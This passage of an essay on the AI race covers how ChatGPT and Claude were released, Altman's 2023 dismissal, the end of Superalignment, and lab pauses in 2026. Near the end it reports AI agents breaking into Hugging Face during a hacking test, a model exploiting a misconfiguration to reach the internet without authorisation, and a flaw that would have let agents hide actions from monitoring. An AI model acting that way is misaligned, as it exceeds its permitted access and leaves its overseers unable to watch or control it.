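The timing depended much more on particular decisions. If the rumour had never reached Altman, OpenAI might have launched its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, about three and a half months later than it did. If OpenAI had released nothing, Pichai thinks Google would have shipped a similar product about nine months later. He would like Google to be seen as close behind, so nine months may be too short.

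There is also some evidence that the wait could have been longer. Altman said in early 2023 that outside developers had been able to use a similar model for about ten months before ChatGPT, and that he had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it. None produced a comparable hit. If OpenAI had never existed, the delay could easily have been a year or more, since Hassabis doubted that language alone would lead to intelligence and Google mostly used its language models to improve search.

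OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months to make it safer, and critics of Anthropic's strategy doubt that the company would have even one month's lead to spend on safety research. If those months would have made a difference, a nine-month delay in 2022 was worth having, even for a technology that would have come anyway.

### As a race

The claim that the technology made a race inevitable has the weakest support. Character.AI opened a capable chatbot to the public in September 2022, and Google did not declare an emergency. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped. Google changed its policy only when ChatGPT became enormously popular and Google's main rival in search began paying to use the technology behind it. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

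According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby nevertheless leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though the reviewer is not convinced. In Mallaby's favour, any popular chatbot would have threatened Google's business, whoever made it. Pichai made a similar point when he compared ChatGPT with YouTube and Instagram, both of which surprised much larger companies. But if Google had released the first successful chatbot, it would have had no rival to catch up with and could have added the technology to its search engine slowly. A race was likely at some point, but the frantic one that began in early 2023 owed a lot to which company released a successful chatbot first and how it did so.

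In a TIME profile, copied on a blog as *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), Amodei instead compares his decision to hold Claude back to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. He says the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly.

His own behaviour doesn't quite fit the game, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each player should betray whatever the other does, and both Anthropic and Google waited. They behaved more like players who prefer to wait as long as everyone else does. Suppose a lab values a world in which everybody waits at 3, releasing its model at 2, and waiting while a rival releases at 0. If it thinks the rival will release with probability π, it should wait only when

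$$3(1-\pi) > 2,$$

which means when π is less than a third. The numbers are illustrative, but in a game like this a false rumour can start a race that none of the players wanted, simply by pushing someone's estimate of π over the line. Better communication can prevent such a race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it achieves little unless somebody can enforce a promise.

### What Claude's delay achieved

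According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had shrunk. Amodei said on an Indian podcast in February 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months" from the wait, and that the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting (NDTV).

His estimate is reasonable if the alternative was an immediate release, since the race might have begun three or four months earlier if Claude had come out in August 2022. Compared with a world without Anthropic, there may have been little or no net delay, because the rumour about Claude seems to have brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. OpenAI decided to hurry and bears responsibility for that, but a lab that builds a powerful model and keeps it private can still frighten its competitors.

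Political scientists call an action like Anthropic's a costly signal, because a company that gives up money to keep its word is more believable than one that only makes a promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed such signals in the release of language models in part of a 2023 report, and warned that how companies reveal a capability matters as well as whether they do. People at OpenAI heard that Claude existed before Anthropic publicly explained that it was holding Claude back. A public promise in the summer of 2022 not to release first might have calmed Altman, but it would also have shown everyone how good Claude was.

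### China as the reason for speed

Altman was warning about foreign rivals well before ChatGPT. Hao quotes an internal memo in which he told staff that OpenAI would have failed in its mission if an authoritarian government built AGI first and misused it, so the company almost certainly had to make rapid technical progress. By 2024 he was making the argument in public, and it had become one of the American industry's main reasons for wanting light regulation.

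China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the fear had some basis. But its companies were behind the American labs each time those labs took one of their biggest steps.

| American system | Early Chinese counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Huawei's PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 months, though Huawei trained it on far less text |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Baidu's Ernie Bot, shown in March 2023 and opened to the public that August | 3½ to 9 months |
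| OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Comparisons between single models are rough, and Baidu's chatbot was clearly weaker at launch than ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A gap that small makes Altman's argument much stronger now than when he wrote the memo. If American labs had stopped for a year in 2025, a Chinese lab could well have overtaken them.

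But in all three cases the Chinese company was following an American example. Baidu also waited for its government's approval before opening Ernie Bot to everyone, so Chinese firms could not move as fast as they liked. A rival that copies is helped by the leader's progress, unlike one that would have got there alone. Anthropic itself complains of copying. According to Robo Rhythms' *Anthropic Says 2028 Decides the US-China AI Race*, a policy paper the company published in 2026 accuses competitors of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the output of leading models and train their own models on it. If Chinese labs keep up this way, faster progress at an American lab also gives them better models to copy.

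China plays little part in the accounts of the actual decisions. In November 2022 Altman was worried about Anthropic, which is also in San Francisco, and that winter Google was worried about Microsoft and OpenAI. The LessWrong review calls China a rationalisation for a competition that people wanted for less noble reasons, and points out that hostile countries have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. Calling China a rationalisation goes too far for 2026, when the rivalry with China is real, but it describes the early years fairly well.

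### The German bomb

The American physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had better evidence than Altman had about China in his early years. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was still working in Germany. Yet in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and handed the research back to civilians. Heisenberg's group never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

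British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb project, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not satisfied. He sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of one of Heisenberg's colleagues and realised that the Germans were about two years behind. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed, and only Rotblat is known to have left because of the news.

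So the mistaken belief explains why the Americans started, but not why they continued after learning it was false. AI companies have less excuse for such a mistake, because Chinese labs publish papers and release many of their models, so anyone can test how far behind those labs are.

The Soviet Union may be a closer parallel to China than Germany is. Soviet scientists had studied nuclear fission before the war, but Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the American design to the Soviets, and the bomb they tested in August 1949 closely copied it. They would very probably have built one eventually without his help. The Americans had started their project to beat Germany, which was barely trying to build a bomb, but their work gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry and a design to copy.

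## Could anyone inside have stopped it?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wanted somebody to have the authority to halt work on AGI, which no physicist at Los Alamos had over the Manhattan Project. So they set up boards that could, at least on paper, overrule whoever was running the lab.

### DeepMind's boards

DeepMind's founders demanded an ethics board when they sold to Google in 2014, and the board may have had legal authority. In 2019, the journalist Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* that Google had signed an agreement giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book.

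Isaacson writes in his biography of Musk that the board's first meeting, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, was also its last. Page and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, attended, although the board might one day have had to overrule them. Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk thought the whole thing was "basically bullshit". Musk had an interest in dismissing the board because he was about to help launch a rival lab, but Google never published the members' names or any record of a second meeting.

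DeepMind was more open about a smaller experiment. In 2016 it started a health division, which worked with British hospitals on Streams, an app for spotting acute kidney injury, and on software for reading eye scans. It invited nine outsiders to review this work. They met four times a year and did not have to sign confidentiality agreements. In the annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), the chair, Julian Huppert, called this "a very unusual and brave arrangement for a commercial company" and said he knew of only one other like it.

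That June the reviewers urged DeepMind to explain how it made money, as Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018) reported. In November DeepMind announced that Streams would move to a new Google health business. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind would scrap the review panel, at least in that form, because a body so focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for international work.

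Huppert had publicly praised the panel's broad access. But Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which relays a 2019 Wall Street Journal report, says members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The reviewers could embarrass DeepMind, but they could not stop Google from reorganising the division and disbanding the panel.

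The founders also spent years trying to win DeepMind a separate legal status. Google ended those talks in 2021, and Olson reported that a council of mostly Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

According to The Wire's reviewers, Mallaby documents how every experiment of this kind failed, including Hassabis's hope that an international body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN would oversee the last steps to AGI. Hassabis now says he will try to be present when the decisions are made. He may do some good there, but Google controls who takes part.

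### Six directors and four votes

OpenAI's directors had far more power than anyone at DeepMind had won. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company, and they chose their own successors. Their legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors, who had no vote. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

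By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company, and Brockman chaired the board. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. Removing Altman took four votes. He and Brockman would vote against it, so the other four all had to vote for it.

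The outsiders depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company, and they came to doubt what he told them. Hagey lists their reasons in detail in an excerpt from *The Optimist*, published in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a joint safety board to approve releases. In late 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had cleared three disputed features of GPT-4, but Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had cleared only one. The directors also learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

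In 2023 one of OpenAI's directors heard at a dinner party that Altman personally owned the company's fund for investing in start-ups. OpenAI later said this was a temporary arrangement and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The false statement about GPT-4 is a much more serious complaint than the failure to mention ChatGPT to the board, because the safety board's approvals were one of the few things outside directors could check. OpenAI's own staff thought ChatGPT was a minor preview, so failing to mention it looks more like carelessness than deceit.

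That October CSET published its report on costly signals, which Toner co-wrote. It compared ChatGPT's release unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. Altman wanted her off the board. By several accounts, he told another director that McCauley thought Toner should go, though McCauley had not said so.

### Seventy pages

Sutskever cast the fourth vote. Hao described his thinking in an Atlantic article adapted from *Empire of AI* and quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* By the summer of 2023, he was spending half his time on safety and thought AGI was close. He told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI, to protect the core scientists from governments that wanted it.

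Hao's sources say he had also lost faith in Altman because he thought Altman's behaviour was ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety, and was also slowing down research. So the scientist who turned against Altman was worried partly that OpenAI might fail to reach AGI at all.

He told the three outside directors that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to Hao's report, which Nolan (2025) repeats in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*.

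Sutskever then compiled about 70 pages of memos, mostly Slack messages and personnel documents with his own commentary, and sent them to the three outsiders as disappearing messages. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, one memo opens with a list of behaviour that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of", and the first item is "Lying".

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about the memos in October 2025. He said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and that most of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked some of the stories with the people they were about. The memos are therefore good evidence that two of Altman's closest colleagues distrusted him, but weaker evidence for the incidents that Sutskever knew only from Murati.

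### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November 2023, the four directors voted on a video call to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. That evening they asked Murati to take over as interim chief executive, and she agreed.

The board fired Altman at noon on Friday, by video call, while he was in Las Vegas for a motor race. Microsoft got a few minutes' notice. OpenAI announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. At a staff meeting that afternoon, someone asked Sutskever whether this was a coup, and he replied that the board was doing its duty to the mission. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, who had led the work on GPT-4.

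That night the remaining executives demanded proof that Altman had lied. According to Hagey, the directors felt they could not provide it because some of their most detailed evidence came from Murati, who was now pressing them for an explanation too.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal resulted from a "breakdown in communication", not from malfeasance or anything to do with finances or safety. Investors were already pushing for Altman's return. Meanwhile the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Amodei in charge, but the merger never happened. Sutskever described the talks in his 2025 testimony and said he had been very unhappy with the idea.

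Altman went to the office on Sunday with a visitor's badge to negotiate. The two sides could not agree, and late that evening the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Hao writes that Sutskever had begun to waver once it seemed that OpenAI might fall apart, and that he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider.

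Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an outside investigation of what had happened.

### Why the directors lost

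Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors held three of the four remaining votes, so they still had the legal power to keep Altman out. But the people at the company would no longer obey them.

Employees sided with the chief executive partly because many were waiting for a share sale worth millions of dollars to some of them. The directors' silence also mattered, because staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four people who wouldn't say what he had done.

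Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had more influence over the outcome than any director. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and had yet to pay much of the money it had promised. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". His offer to hire the whole staff made their threat to resign believable.

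Nadella's offer also weakened the strongest argument for the directors. When executives warned Toner that the company might collapse, she reportedly replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Under OpenAI's charter she had a point, because a nonprofit founded to protect humanity from dangerous AI should be willing to close if it becomes dangerous itself. But if OpenAI had closed that week, most of its researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss the people in charge.

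The directors weren't trying to stop the work. Shear came closest to wanting that. He had written in September that if AI was advancing at a speed of 10, he would aim for a 1 or 2. But when he took the job, he said publicly that he would not have accepted it "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". If the directors had won, OpenAI would still have been building AGI, though probably more carefully and under Amodei or another leader.

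### Safety or honesty?

The first reports made the crisis look like a battle over safety. Reuters reported on 22 November that researchers had sent the board a letter warning about a powerful discovery called Q*, although a source told The Verge that the board never received one. Roose wrote in his New York Times column that week that "Team Capitalism won". But Shear had already written that Monday that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

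In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The host of WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* called the episode "mired in secrecy and confusion". OpenAI is partly responsible for that, because the investigation never produced a written report, as Tech Brew notes.

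| Account | Main evidence | What it gives as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters and Roose, November 2023 | Unnamed insiders; public events | Fear of a breakthrough; a clash between idealists and business |
| WilmerHale, March 2024 | Interviews and company documents, unpublished | Loss of trust, not safety |
| Hagey, March 2025 | Interviews | Misleading statements to directors, some about safety approvals |
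| Hao, May 2025 | Interviews with more than 90 current and former staff | Sutskever's and Murati's doubts about Altman's leadership |
| Farrow and Marantz, April 2026 | The memos and Amodei's notes | A long pattern of alleged deception |
| Sworn testimony, 2025 and 2026 | Sutskever, Murati and Altman | Dishonesty and bad management |

The later accounts mostly agree that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he misled them. Safety was relevant for two reasons: the worst example concerned safety approvals for GPT-4, and the directors thought honesty was unusually important in someone who might one day control AGI. Semafor quotes Farrow and Marantz's report that the memos convinced some directors that Altman "could not be trusted", although his job made him responsible for humanity's future. None of these accounts describes the directors as dismissing him to stop a particular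 dangerous model.

Murati's evidence has become stronger over time. When The New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had taken complaints about Altman to the board, she denied trying to get him fired. At the 2026 trial, jurors watched a recorded deposition in which a lawyer asked whether, by late 2023, she had believed Altman was honest. She hesitated and answered, "Not always," according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*. She added that he sometimes undermined her work and encouraged divisions among executives.

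Jurors also saw a memo she wrote in 2022, before the crisis, when no one yet had a reason to take sides. In it, she complained of "constant panic" and a "do-everything and do it fast" approach. Her complaint was mainly about management, but a company in that state is unlikely to follow its safety procedures carefully.

Altman has admitted to less than this. A person familiar with his thinking told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. In March 2024 he apologised for not handling that dispute with more grace, but said he had believed the director was harming OpenAI. In 2026 he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty. Some had fallen out with him or gone to work for competitors, but Murati and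 Sutskever had both signed the letter demanding his return, so they were not simply his enemies.

### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever still led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to find, within four years, a way to control systems much smarter than people. The team's only real protection was OpenAI's public promise to give it a fifth of the company's computing power.

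Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker, says the team got between 1 and 2%, on the oldest hardware. This fits Fortune's earlier report. OpenAI had spread the promise over four years, so it could in principle have caught up, but Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Leike, who went to Anthropic, wrote as he left OpenAI that safety culture had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In 2026, Altman admitted to The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor fit with much of traditional AI safety, though he said the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

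When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." One confused answer from a press officer is poor evidence of what a company's scientists are doing. The computing figures are better evidence, because the company could use any chips it did not give the team for other work.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

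To avoid depending on anyone's judgement in a crisis, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outran the company's safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while its competitors went ahead.

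Anyone who accepts the pre-emption argument should find this rule reasonable. But if every lab adopted it, at most one would have to stop at any time, because only one can be ahead, and each could avoid stopping by deciding that the race was close.

### Pauses of weeks

A few months later the labs began to pause training anyway. During a test of their hacking skills in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had strengthened its defences.

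| Lab | What it stopped | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning for coming products; its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | The Hugging Face attack and stronger controls |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days, until 1 October | A model's unauthorised internet access |
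| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | Better safeguards, with no incident behind it |

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, outsiders might not have known that the pause was over. OpenAI had used teams of agents to attack its own defences and fixed the holes they found. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the pause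 had lasted long enough.

Anthropic's delay is more impressive because no accident forced it. Amodei announced it on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models to security, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January. He also acknowledges that continuing smaller-scale research will make up part of the lost time.

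In these pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work without a law, a treaty or a rival's agreement. That disproves the claim that a lab physically cannot stop, or that competitors would ruin it if it did. But both companies paused to train the next model more safely, and neither has publicly considered whether to build it.

A six-week delay costs a company like Anthropic some sales, but giving up frontier training would break its business, because it can hardly meet its computing commitments without selling better models. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion from new shareholders, when the news could no longer lower the offer price.

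### Asking somebody else to do it

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that labs could in theory slow down whenever they like, but names competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to doing it together. Since September the heads of the labs have mostly asked for rules that would bind every lab.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. "We can't pause," Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had already said that week, "because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which quotes him, also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator who accuses technology companies of asking for regulation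 in public while paying lobbyists to fight it. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, they appealed again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, lists what Amodei wanted from Congress: risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block a training run or a release. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

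Amodei also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to help develop the next one. If a generation of models takes *G* months and the wait adds *w* months to each, progress falls to this fraction of its former pace:

$$\frac{G}{G+w}.$$

If each generation takes six months and the wait adds two and a half, development would run at about 71% of its former pace. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working on the next model without using the new one. Even the full slowdown would not stop the labs. The power to block a training run would be a much bigger change, since an official could then stop a lab from training a model, which neither OpenAI's directors nor DeepMind's ethics board managed to do.

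David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He may be right about the costs to small companies, but his charge doesn't explain why Anthropic moved engineers away from its own products before any rule required it.

The administration prefers the accord. In early December its officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board will aim to meet by the same date to review compliance, but none of these steps requires a company to stop training.

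### The staff's own power

Staff are the only group that has forced a frontier lab's board to back down. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees got their chief executive reinstated in about two days because they were ready to leave together.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees from across the frontier labs signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and advance beyond people's ability to control it, and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for a pause or threaten to resign. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who now works at the rival lab Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such tools themselves before the government gets involved.

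Ya Libnan reports that by late November some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely. If several hundred researchers refused to work on the next model, they could probably delay it for longer than any pause so far has lasted. But such a refusal would be harder to organise than the revolt of 2023, when OpenAI's staff had jobs waiting at Microsoft doing the same research for similar pay. People who want the research to stop would have to give up the work and hope that colleagues at the other labs did the same.

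Pachocki has been part of both movements. He resigned in support of Altman in 2023, came back, and replaced Sutskever as chief scientist the following May. He also signed the 2026 statement. That September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".
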